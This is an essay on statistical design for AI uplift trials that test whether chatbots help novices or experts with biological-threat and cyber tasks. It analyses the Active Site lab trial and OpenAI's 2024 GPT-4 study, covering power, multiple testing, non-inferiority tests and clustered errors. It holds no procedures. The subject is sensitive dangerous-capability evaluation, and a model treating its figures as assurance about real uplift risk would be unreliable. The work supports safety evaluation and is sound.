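Active Site tried to reduce this problem with its four-hour course in using AI. People in the AI group then sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their use varied widely. Some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, even though the work often involved judging how something looked. Hong and colleagues suggest that using AI well may require more skill than participants gained from the training, and they recommend more frequent training in future trials.

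More time does not help people who do not know they are on the wrong track. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial. Of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials, 31 used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method in their last attempt at molecular cloning before giving up or running out of time.

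The original analysis missed most of these errors. It counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials, but many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Of the 29 people who used a workable approach, 12 (41%) succeeded. A few more weeks might have helped the other 17, but the 31 with the wrong approach would have needed better advice or some way of discovering their mistake.

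Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from mid-2025 handled poor prompts much worse than models from 2026. Practice at writing prompts could therefore have made a real difference in the trial. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful, perhaps because spending time with a chatbot doesn't by itself teach someone to use it well.

Working with AI may not teach participants the task. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used AI for explanations instead of having it do the work. If the same happens in a long uplift study, people who delegate to AI may lead at first, while those without it learn more from the early stages and catch up later. A short trial would then overstate the uplift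 for a long project, unless AI could keep doing the delegated work to the end.

### Who stays for a long trial

Long trials give participants more time to learn, but they also make dropout and contamination more likely. Some people may even refuse to join a trial that requires them to go without AI for weeks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR experiment begun in August 2025 lost potential participants because more and more software developers did not want to work without AI. The researchers believe this made AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

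For example, if AI adds 30 percentage points for half of the people eligible for a study and 10 points for the other half, the average uplift is 20 points. If half of the 30-point group refuses to take part, the average among the rest is about 17 points. Random assignment cannot correct this because it happens after those people have refused.

Becker and colleagues had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Their time measurements had become unreliable too, because some developers ran several AI agents at once. If one person takes turns checking on three agents, each working on a different task, it is unclear how much of that person's time to count toward each task.

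A long trial can keep most of its participants. In the Active Site trial, participants earned hourly pay plus a bonus for completing the study, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. But they were novices in biology, and many did not regularly use AI for laboratory work. Recruiting professionals who already rely on AI every day would probably be harder.

### Choosing a limit

The time limit should follow from the threat model. Active Site gave each participant 156 hours over 39 sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work. RAND gave its participants one working day. Someone who worked full-time on a harmful project for six months would have about 1,000 hours, more than six times what Active Site allowed and more than 100 times what RAND allowed.

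With enough time, an attacker could learn the basics without AI, so AI help would matter less if it only sped up learning and more if it overcame obstacles that extra time could not. A developer concerned about patient, well-funded groups should therefore be cautious about taking reassurance from a short trial that finds no uplift.

Speed can still matter when an attacker has no fixed deadline. Suppose the police have a 5% chance of discovering a project in any given week, and the group behind it will succeed if it isn't caught. A project that takes 40 weeks has a 13% chance of escaping discovery (0.95⁴⁰). If AI halves the time to 20 weeks, the chance rises to 36% (0.95²⁰). An uplift study in which both groups eventually finish would show no difference in success rates, even though AI had almost tripled the chance of completing the real project.

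Some attacks have a deadline. An attacker who wants to exploit a newly published software flaw has to act before the target installs the fix, which may take days or weeks. A short time limit is realistic in a study of this threat, and the most important result is how much AI speeds participants up.

Researchers also need to specify whether they are limiting working hours or calendar time. METR counted only the hours a person actively worked, while Active Site reported completion times in calendar days. AI agents can save a person many hours of work by running overnight, but they cannot make cells grow faster. A limit on working hours suits studies of an attacker with little time to spare, while a limit in calendar days suits studies of one trying to finish before being discovered.

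Few studies can run for as long as a determined attacker would work. Researchers who have to stop earlier can report results from several points in the study, which at least shows whether the gap between the groups was growing or shrinking at the end. Extrapolating past the end is riskier, because progress may stop at an obstacle that no participant has reached yet.

A report should at least state how long participants had. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that developers' published summaries often leave it unclear whether people had a day or a week.

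## Sample size when few people succeed

A trial with a well-chosen task and a generous time limit can still miss a real effect if too few people take part, especially when few of them succeed. In the Active Site laboratory trial, five people in the control arm and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. If ten had finished with AI instead of four, the AI group would have done about twice as well as the control arm, but the result would still not have been statistically significant. Chance alone would give the AI group at least ten of the 15 finishers about one time in seven.

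### False positives and missed effects

A *false positive* occurs when researchers find an effect even though AI makes no difference. They choose the acceptable rate of false positives in advance, usually 5%, and call a result significant only if chance alone would produce such a large difference less often than that. Testing for a difference in either direction (a two-sided test) requires more people than testing for one direction only, such as AI improving performance (a one-sided test).

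The opposite error is to miss a real effect. A trial with 80% power to detect a doubling of the success rate will miss a real doubling one time in five. Researchers who already know how many people they can recruit can calculate the *smallest detectable effect*, the smallest true uplift that their trial would probably find.

A finding of "no significant uplift" means little without the study's chance of detecting a real effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial that divided 30 experts among three groups and found no significant uplift. If the groups were equal, each had ten people, and a one-sided test comparing two of them would detect an AI-driven rise in the success rate from 20% to 60% only about 58% of the time.

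### The sample-size formula

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for comparing two success rates:

n = [zα × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + zβ × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

- n is the number of people needed in each group.
- p₀ is the expected success rate in the control arm, and p₁ is the expected rate with AI.
- p̄ is the average of p₀ and p₁.
- zα depends on the accepted rate of false positives. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and 1.960 for a two-sided one.
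- zβ depends on the power. It is 0.842 for 80% power, 1.282 for 90% and 1.645 for 95%.

The top of the fraction reflects how much success rates vary by chance, and the bottom is the square of the difference researchers hope to detect. Halving the difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They chose a one-sided 5% test and 90% power. The average of the two rates is 29.6%, so the first term in the brackets is 1.645 × 0.646 = 1.06 and the second is 1.282 × 0.627 = 0.80. The square of their sum is about 3.48, and dividing by 0.216² gives about 75 people per group. A two-sided test would have needed 92 per group.

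The next table keeps the same test and the same power and changes only the expected success rates.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 75 |
| 18.8% | 37.6% | 2 | 97 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | 349 |
| 6.6% | 33% | 5 | 38 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 2,530 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 310 |

Doubling a rate of 18.8% adds almost 19 percentage points, while doubling the 6.6% that Active Site observed adds fewer than seven, so the second doubling takes more than three times as many people to detect. Detecting a fivefold rise from 6.6% would take only 38 people per group. With 76 and 77 people in its two groups and a control rate of 6.6%, the trial had 90% power to detect a rise to about 23%, a 3.5-fold uplift.

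Many trials are smaller. The studies Paskov and colleagues discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial of that median size, split into two groups of 55, would have about a 31% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Dropouts increase the required sample size further. Active Site aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts and enrolled 153. Counting people who leave as failures, as Hong and colleagues did, lowers both groups' success rates. If the planned rates applied only to people who stayed, and 16% of each group left, the expected rates would fall to 15.8% and 33.9%, and the trial would need 96 people per group.

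### Power after the fact

Once Hong and colleagues knew the control arm's real success rate, they recalculated the trial's power as about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

The control arm's odds of success were 6.6 ÷ 93.4, or about 0.071. Doubling the odds gives 0.141, which corresponds to a success rate of 12.4%. Tripling them gives 0.212, or 17.5%. At such low rates, the odds ratios of 2 and 3 are fairly close to the risk ratios of 1.9 and 2.65.

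The trial's original plan assumed a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, an odds ratio of about 2.9. At roughly the same odds ratio, the low success rate reduced the power from 90% to 73%. Even 73% may be too high, because the formula above gives 34% and 67% for the two odds ratios, and when successes are rare, the test that Hong and colleagues finally used is stricter than the formula assumes.

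Such calculations are useful only if the effect size is hypothetical. Using the *observed* effect adds no information, because a result that is far from significant will always appear to have had low power. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by taking only the control arm's rate from the data.

### How far off the guesses were

Active Site based its assumptions on pilot work and expert advice. The planned rates for each task show where they went wrong.

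| Task | Internet only, planned | Internet only, actual | With AI, planned | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The predicted success rate for cell culture without AI was almost exactly right, although Hong and colleagues later described success at this task as much higher than anticipated. The other two tasks were more than three times harder than assumed. The researchers had expected AI to help most with cloning, by 27 percentage points, and least with cell culture, by five. In the trial, cell culture showed the largest gain and cloning showed none.

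Outsiders did not predict the results much better. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The last column of the table below shows the sample size the formula gives for each pair of predictions.

| Source of the prediction | Internet only | With AI | People needed per group |
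|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 388 |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 281 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | – |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a beginner struggling with procedures they consider routine. But there were only 17 virologists, and their forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's. When the Institute repeatedly resampled the forecasts, superforecasters still had the lowest medians and virologists the highest more than 75% of the time. This is moderate evidence for the order of the groups, but only weak evidence about the size of the gaps between them.

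For someone planning a trial, the last column matters more than whose forecast was closest. Informed people forecasting the same experiment made predictions that imply sample sizes from 75 to 388 participants per group. If the median forecast had been correct, Active Site's trial would have had about 76% power with its group sizes, instead of 90%.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the control group stayed at 6.6%, detecting a rise to 11% would take about 710 people per group. The forecasts may be too low this time, since AI benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. But a trial planned around them would need a different task or measure of success.

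### Pilot studies and task difficulty

A small pilot cannot fix this problem, because it gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 4 of 20 people succeed in a pilot, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to about 40%. Detecting a doubling takes 281 people per group if the true rate is 8%, and about 24 if it is about 40%. To estimate a rate near 7% to within five percentage points, a pilot would need about 95 people, more than Active Site had in either group of its trial.

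Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or longer trials that give more people time to succeed. A cheaper option is to plan for several possible success rates and recruit enough people for the lowest plausible one. Researchers can also check the combined success rate partway through, without learning who is in which group, and recruit more people if it is low. They have to write that rule down before the trial starts, because otherwise they could keep recruiting until the result suited them.

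Small pilots are better at showing why people fail than at estimating how many will eventually succeed. Romero-Severson and colleagues, whose ten-person study lacked the power for significant results, likewise put mechanisms ahead of statistical significance. A pilot could have shown Active Site, for example, that beginners were choosing the wrong DNA.

The best task difficulty depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. If AI raises success on a very hard task from 1% to 20%, 43 people per group are enough to detect it. If AI only doubles the rate to 2%, the trial needs 2,530 per group. Very hard tasks are therefore useful for detecting a dramatic change in ability but poorly suited to measuring a modest one.

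### Easier and graded outcomes

If researchers cannot recruit enough people, they can choose an outcome that more participants will reach. In the Active Site trial, 23.7% of the control arm reached the cloning milestone. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 68 people per group, compared with 349 to detect a doubling of the rate of completing the core sequence.

But people who could already get partway have less to gain from AI, so the ratio of success rates is often smaller for easier outcomes. The AI group reached the cloning milestone only 1.2 times as often as the control group. Even for cell culture, where more than half of each group succeeded, a trial would need about 220 people per group to have 90% power to detect a difference as large as the one Active Site observed.

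Graded scores can also reduce the number of people needed. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and AI raises everyone's score by the same small amount. If only 6.6% of people reach the pass mark, comparing average scores requires roughly a quarter as many participants as comparing pass rates, because the average also includes improvements by people who remain below the pass mark. As with milestones, though, a higher average does not necessarily mean that more people would finish.

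Hickey and colleagues also mention combining participants from several sites or recruiting people who differ less from one another. Several laboratories running the same task could together recruit a larger sample than any could alone. Recruiting only similar people makes differences between study groups easier to detect, but the result then applies to a narrower population.

### Pooling the tasks

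Hong and colleagues also tried to get more information from the participants they had by combining the results of all five tasks, after the trial, in a *Bayesian hierarchical model*. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values and updates it with the data. A hierarchical model assumes that related quantities, such as AI's effects on different laboratory tasks, are similar but not identical.

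The model moves each task's estimate toward the average for all tasks, and moves it further when the task has little data. In a simplified version:

adjusted estimate = w × the task's own estimate + (1 − w) × average across tasks

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the true effects vary from task to task, and s is the uncertainty in this task's own estimate. Suppose AI appears to lower success on one task by 3 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 6 points, while the average effect is a gain of 5 points. If true effects typically vary by 3 points, w is 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2. The adjusted estimate is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 5, a gain of 3.4 points.

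Active Site's main result changed direction in much the same way.

| What the figure describes | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence interval) |
| Completing all three core tasks, from the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible interval) |
| Succeeding at a typical task of this kind, from the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible interval) |

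The first and last intervals share the upper limit of 2.62 by coincidence. The first is based on nine people finishing the core sequence. The last uses all five tasks to make a prediction for a single laboratory task that the trial did not include. A 95% *credible interval* has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right, whereas a 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials.

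The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps on a typical task. This is better evidence of a modest benefit than the results of the nine finishers alone, but it depends on the tasks being similar enough to pool. More than three quarters of the trial's successes came from micropipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks. If AI is much worse at helping with cloning, as the participants' experience suggests, the average is a poor guide to how much it helps at the step where most people got stuck.

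Hong and colleagues chose this model after the trial, so they could have picked one that gave a convenient answer. They reduced that risk by selecting the model that best predicted held-out results, and the alternatives gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The upper limit for one task also does not apply to a whole project. If three independent steps each had an uplift of 1.42 times, the combined uplift would be about 2.9 times.

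### OpenAI's 2024 study and the problem of many tests

The more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. The best-known dispute about this in uplift research concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The model it tested, GPT-4, is long out of date, but the statistical disagreement still matters.

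OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each person answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. The biologists given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version, so the trial could not fairly compare how much AI helped each group.

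AI raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among biologists and by 0.25 among students. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. In a footnote, it added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

The footnote refers to the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the accepted rate of false positives by the number of tests. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, for both biologists and students, which would make 50 tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The correction reduces that chance to about 5% by using a 0.1% significance level for each test.

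That protection reduces power. With 25 people per group and 80% power, a single one-sided test can detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). At the 0.1% significance level, the smallest detectable effect is about 1.1 standard deviations. Keeping it at 0.7 would take 2.5 times as many people.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction was inappropriate. It guards against researchers who try dozens of comparisons with no clear idea in advance and then publicise whichever one gives a significant result. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether AI makes people more accurate, and Marcus argued that a single test of overall accuracy would have answered it. He also pointed out that failing to find a significant effect with groups of 25 does not show that there is no effect.

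The case for the correction is that OpenAI did not single out overall accuracy as its main measure. It also reported completeness, innovation, speed and perceived difficulty, and a significant result on any of them might have made headlines. A test chosen after seeing the data is less reliable than one chosen beforehand, even when the choice seems obvious.

On one of the five tasks, four of the 25 biologists with AI scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus noted that this could mean AI made success four times as likely. But if AI made no difference, the AI group would still include at least four of the five high scorers about 17% of the time, and Marcus had picked this task from several. It is stronger evidence that biologists with AI did better on all five tasks. Marcus put the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 32, but this assumes the tasks are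 independent, and the same 50 people did all of them.

Marcus was right about the main question, because a test of overall accuracy did not need a correction for dozens of narrower comparisons. Reporting the uncorrected result only in a footnote made the study more reassuring than it should have been. The correction was reasonable for claims about particular tasks. Walsh later wrote that the results would have been significant without it, but in the footnote OpenAI claimed this only for total accuracy.

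OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance alone, because missing a real risk may be much worse than raising a false alarm. It also said it did not know how large a gain in accuracy would be dangerous, which it could not have learned from a larger sample.

### Choosing the analysis in advance

Active Site avoided much of this dispute by registering one main outcome, completion of the core sequence, before participants began. Its planned statistical test relied on an approximation that works poorly when there are few successes, so the researchers switched to Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly. They registered the change after the trial had started but before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour a particular result.

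Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without correcting for multiple tests, arguing that each task measured a different skill. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Among participants who attended enough sessions, the improvement in cell culture had a P value of 0.025, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce an improvement at least that large 2.5% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would have required a P value of 0.0125 or less, so the result is best treated as a promising hypothesis for the next trial to test.

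Researchers disagree about how strict future trials should be. Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, put more weight on missed dangers. They recommend keeping the 5% threshold, planning for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and correcting leniently for multiple tests. They also recommend reporting results with and without the correction.

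The table applies these standards to one-sided tests with a control success rate of 6.6%.

| Standard | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, 90% power (Active Site's plan) | 349 | 38 |
| 5% threshold, 95% power (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 441 | 47 |
| 0.5% threshold, 90% power | 608 | 66 |
| 0.5% threshold, 95% power | 727 | 78 |

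The disagreement hardly matters for a fivefold rise, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, because a trial about the size of Active Site's comes close to meeting both standards. No laboratory trial so far has come near either standard for a doubling, so researchers have to decide which error they would rather risk. Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for studies of harmful tasks, provided that a positive result leads first to a larger trial or temporary precautions and not directly to a permanent decision.

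Kelly and colleagues estimate that a study needs about four times as many participants to find out whether AI helps one kind of person more than another as it does to measure the average effect.

Safety concerns, as well as money, limit sample size. OpenAI kept its sample small partly because every participant learned something about creating biological threats, and every repeat of the study would expose a new group to that information. A similar trial with 727 people per group would involve more than 1,400 participants.

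## How many results are needed to tell an effect from luck

Investors have a similar problem when they choose a fund manager. A manager who beats the market three years running may be skilled or lucky, and the main way to find out is to wait for a longer record. Financial statisticians have calculated how long that record needs to be, and their reasoning helps explain why some uplift trials need many more participants than others.

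### How long an investment record has to be

A manager's *information ratio* compares the average gain over a benchmark, such as a stock market index, with how much that gain varies from year to year:

information ratio = average yearly return above the benchmark ÷ standard deviation of those yearly returns

A manager who beats the index by 2 percentage points in an average year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5. Good and bad luck gradually cancel out, so evidence of skill accumulates, but only with the square root of the record:

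strength of evidence = information ratio × √(number of years)

To pass a one-sided 5% test, the information ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years has to reach 1.645. That takes (1.645 ÷ 0.5)², or about 11 years, with a ratio of 0.5, and 2.7 years with a ratio of 1. Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, points out that this calculation is an ordinary t-test, the standard check of whether an average differs from zero. The Sharpe ratio is closely related to the information ratio, but it measures performance against a nearly riskless investment.

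Even after 11 years, a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only about a 50% chance of passing the test, because bad luck is as likely as good. By Pav's rule of thumb, an 80% chance takes 6.2 ÷ ratio² years, or about 25 years for this manager. A 90% chance, the power that Active Site planned for, would take about 34 years. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists neglecting statistical power as one of five common mistakes in judging investment performance.

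Bailey and López de Prado (2012), in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, extended the calculation to other benchmarks and to returns that do not follow a bell curve. Their *minimum track record length* is:

n = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + ((γ₄ − 1) ÷ 4) × SR²] × (zα ÷ (SR − SR*))²

- n is the number of returns needed, for example the number of months.
- SR is the Sharpe ratio observed over the record, in the same units (monthly if the returns are monthly).
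- SR* is the benchmark ratio that the manager has to beat.
- zα is again 1.645.
- γ₃ is skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains.
- γ₄ is kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme results are more common.

The expression in square brackets adjusts for the shape of the returns. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the example of a fund with 24 months of monthly returns, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 and occasional severe losses. If its returns followed a bell curve, about 15 months would be enough to show that the ratio was above zero. With the fund's actual pattern of returns, it needs about 35 months, so its record is too short.

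The last part of the formula, SR − SR*, is the gap between performance and the benchmark, and halving it makes the required record four times as long. A manager with an annual ratio of 1 needs about 2.7 years of daily returns to show that the true ratio is above 0, but almost 11 years to show that it is above 0.5.

### A stronger baseline takes more people

Bailey and López de Prado were writing about investments, so their formula applies to uplift trials only by analogy, and researchers should not use it to set the size of a trial. But the sample-size formula for comparing two success rates also divides by the square of a gap, here the difference between the success rates of the AI group and the control arm. In this analogy, people correspond to years and the control arm to the benchmark. A trial has an extra source of uncertainty because researchers have to estimate the control arm's success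 rate, whereas an investor can look up the return on an index.

The table shows how many people a trial needs for 90% power in a one-sided 5% test, using the earlier hypothetical model that gives a 40% success rate.

| What the control arm may use | Control arm's success rate | Difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside information | 5% | 35 points | 23 |
| Internet without AI | 20% | 20 points | 89 |
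| Ordinary internet, with AI search summaries | 25% | 15 points | 166 |
| The new model with safeguards on | 30% | 10 points | 388 |
| A freely downloadable model | 32% | 8 points | 615 |
| The previous commercial model, safeguards off | 36% | 4 points | 2,521 |

Replacing the internet-only control with a downloadable model makes the gap 2.5 times smaller, and the trial needed to detect it almost seven times larger. If researchers kept 89 people per group, they would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the new model's advantage over the downloadable one. A developer who compares a new model with a strong alternative in a small trial will therefore usually find no significant uplift, even if the model adds something.

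Research on training health professionals shows the same pattern. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, report typical effects of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations when researchers compare teaching with no teaching, but often only 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two active teaching methods. By their formula, a two-sided test with 80% power needs about 25 people per group to detect an effect of 0.8 and 393 to detect an effect of 0.2. They find that studies comparing two active methods have the most severe shortages of participants.

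### What counts as an independent result

Researchers overstate how much evidence they have if they treat every result in a trial as independent. The 76 people in Active Site's control arm each had five tasks, which makes 380 results. But people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, so a second result from the same person adds less information than a result from someone new.

The *design effect* measures how much information this overlap costs:

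design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

independent results = total results ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of results from each person and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. When Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial, they assumed, rather than measured, a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. If that figure applied to every pair of tasks, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, and the 380 results would be worth about 146 independent ones. They would be worth the full 380 with no correlation and only 76 with a perfect correlation.

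Giving the same people more tasks soon adds little information. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.4, 76 people doing any number of tasks can never provide more information about the average success rate than 190 people (76 ÷ 0.4) doing one task each.

People can also influence each other. A team that writes one plan produces one result, no matter how many members it has. Even people who work separately may pick up habits from those around them. A *cluster* is a set of results that may resemble each other, such as those from one person, team or classroom. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations within clusters between 0 and 0.20. Small correlations matter when clusters are large. Active Site ran morning and afternoon sessions and kept its two groups in separate spaces, so about 38 people worked alongside each other if the sessions were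 equally full. A correlation of just 0.02 among them would give a design effect of 1.74 and reduce a group of 76 people to the equivalent of 44. Participants were supposed to work independently, but two sessions per group are too few to tell with any confidence whether they did.

Researchers who already have their data can calculate a *clustered standard error*. A standard error measures the uncertainty in an average, and the usual formula assumes that every result is independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for tests of AI models that allows for related results:

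clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of results and s̄ is their average. The sum covers every pair of different results sᵢ and sⱼ from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If two results from one person are both above average or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and adds to the standard error. If results from the same person are unrelated, these products roughly cancel out and the standard error stays close to SE.

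Miller applied the formula to three public benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. The clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times the ordinary ones. A standard error three times as large means that the answers gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent answers would. The method is decades old, but researchers testing AI models have often not used it. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library meant to make it routine.

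Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. This is a problem for Zhang and colleagues' question sets, where ten people gave all the novices' answers. The crossover design mostly cancels differences in general ability, but not differences in how much AI helps each person. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average from ten people has a standard error of at least 3.2 points (10 ÷ √10), even if each answers thousands of questions.

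The same problem arises when researchers run an AI system repeatedly without a human participant. Miller gives an example in which questions are assumed to range evenly from very hard to very easy. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, but even unlimited repeats would reduce it by only two thirds, because the score would still depend on which questions were chosen. The ten runs of each model on Zhang and colleagues' virology exercise therefore show how consistently the models handled that exercise, but not how they would do on another one.

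### Testing whether uplift is below a limit

A trial that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect an effect. If AI doubled a success rate of 6.6%, a trial with ten people in each group would miss the doubling about 98% of the time. If regulators accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety, the easiest way to pass would be to run a very small trial.

In RAND's cyber trial, Aguirre and colleagues estimated an 18-point gain for novices on the easiest challenge, but the result was not statistically significant. The margin of error was close to 20 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of almost 40 points.

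To show that uplift is small, researchers have to start by assuming that it is large. Before the trial, they choose the largest uplift they would consider acceptable, such as a doubling, and assume that the true uplift is at least that large. They reject this assumption only if the whole 95% confidence interval falls below the limit. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority test*, because they use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. An *equivalence test* adds a lower limit, to show that two treatments are about equally good. Studies of harmful tasks usually need only the upper limit, because there is no danger in AI making attackers less successful.

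For a risk ratio, the top of the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

upper limit = observed risk ratio × e^(1.96 × √[(1 − p₁) ÷ (n × p₁) + (1 − p₀) ÷ (n × p₀)])

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI. Rare successes make the fractions large and the interval wide. If 6.6% of each group succeeds and AI makes no difference, the upper limit is typically about 2 with 226 people per group, but chance would push it above 2 about half the time. For a 90% chance of getting below 2, the trial needs 619 people per group.

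| Uplift to rule out | People per group for a typical upper limit at that level | People per group for a 90% chance of getting below it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 90 | 246 |
| 2 times | 226 | 619 |
| 1.5 times | 661 | 1,809 |

Ruling out the fivefold uplift that Anthropic used as a warning sign in 2025 would take only about 115 people per group at this success rate. Detecting a doubling takes 349 people per group, and ruling one out takes more, partly because the standard of proof is stricter. The whole 95% interval must fall below the limit, which keeps the chance of false reassurance to 2.5%.

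These figures assume that AI has no effect. If the true uplift is 1.3 times, researchers need about 1,400 people per group to show that it is below 2. The closer the true uplift is to 2, the more evidence they need to show that it is lower.

In Active Site's study, the AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, but the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio reached 2.62. The result is therefore evidence against a tripling of the success rate, but not against a doubling. Hong and colleagues did not set out to test whether uplift was below a set limit. If they had chosen a limit of 3 after seeing the interval, the test would have meant little, because they would already have known that the result passed.

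When the starting rate is low, a limit in percentage points can look stricter than it is. Active Site's data are evidence against a gain of more than about seven points, but a seven-point gain would more than double the starting rate of 6.6%.

This kind of test discourages small trials, but careless trials can pass it more easily. Uplift looks smaller if the control group is contaminated or the AI group hardly uses AI. These problems make an effect harder to find in an ordinary trial, but in a test for low uplift they make it easier to declare a model safe. Researchers can check for this by requiring the result to stay below the limit both among everyone enrolled and among those who followed the rules. They should also confirm that people in the AI group actually used it.

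If there is no agreed limit, researchers can instead choose a sample size that will give a precise estimate. Naqvi and colleagues recommend this when the goal is to measure an effect's size rather than to detect it. In their examples, detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 63 people per group, while measuring an effect to within 0.2 standard deviations takes 193.

### Checking results before the end

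Researchers running a large trial may want to compare the groups before everyone has taken part. A clear early result would let them warn the developer sooner and avoid teaching more people about a dangerous subject. But testing more than once, like measuring more outcomes, raises the risk of a false positive. If AI has no effect and researchers test at the 5% level both halfway through and at the end, the chance of a false positive is about 8%.

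To keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%, researchers can plan their looks at the data in advance and set a stricter threshold for each one. Under the common O'Brien–Fleming rule, researchers running a one-sided trial with two looks would stop halfway only if the P value was below about 0.9%. Otherwise, they would continue to the end and use a threshold of about 4.7%. The early threshold is so strict that the final test loses little power.

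In the trial that compares a 40% success rate with 20%, researchers might take their first look after 45 people per group and stop only if the AI group was ahead by at least about 23 percentage points. With a true difference of 20 points, this would happen about 38% of the time. Every trial that stopped early would overestimate the uplift, because the stopping threshold is higher than the true difference. Risk estimates based on such a result should allow for this.

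Researchers can also stop a trial because it is unlikely to give an answer, for example if almost nobody in either group is succeeding. Stopping saves money and limits participants' exposure to dangerous information, but it is not evidence that the model is safe.

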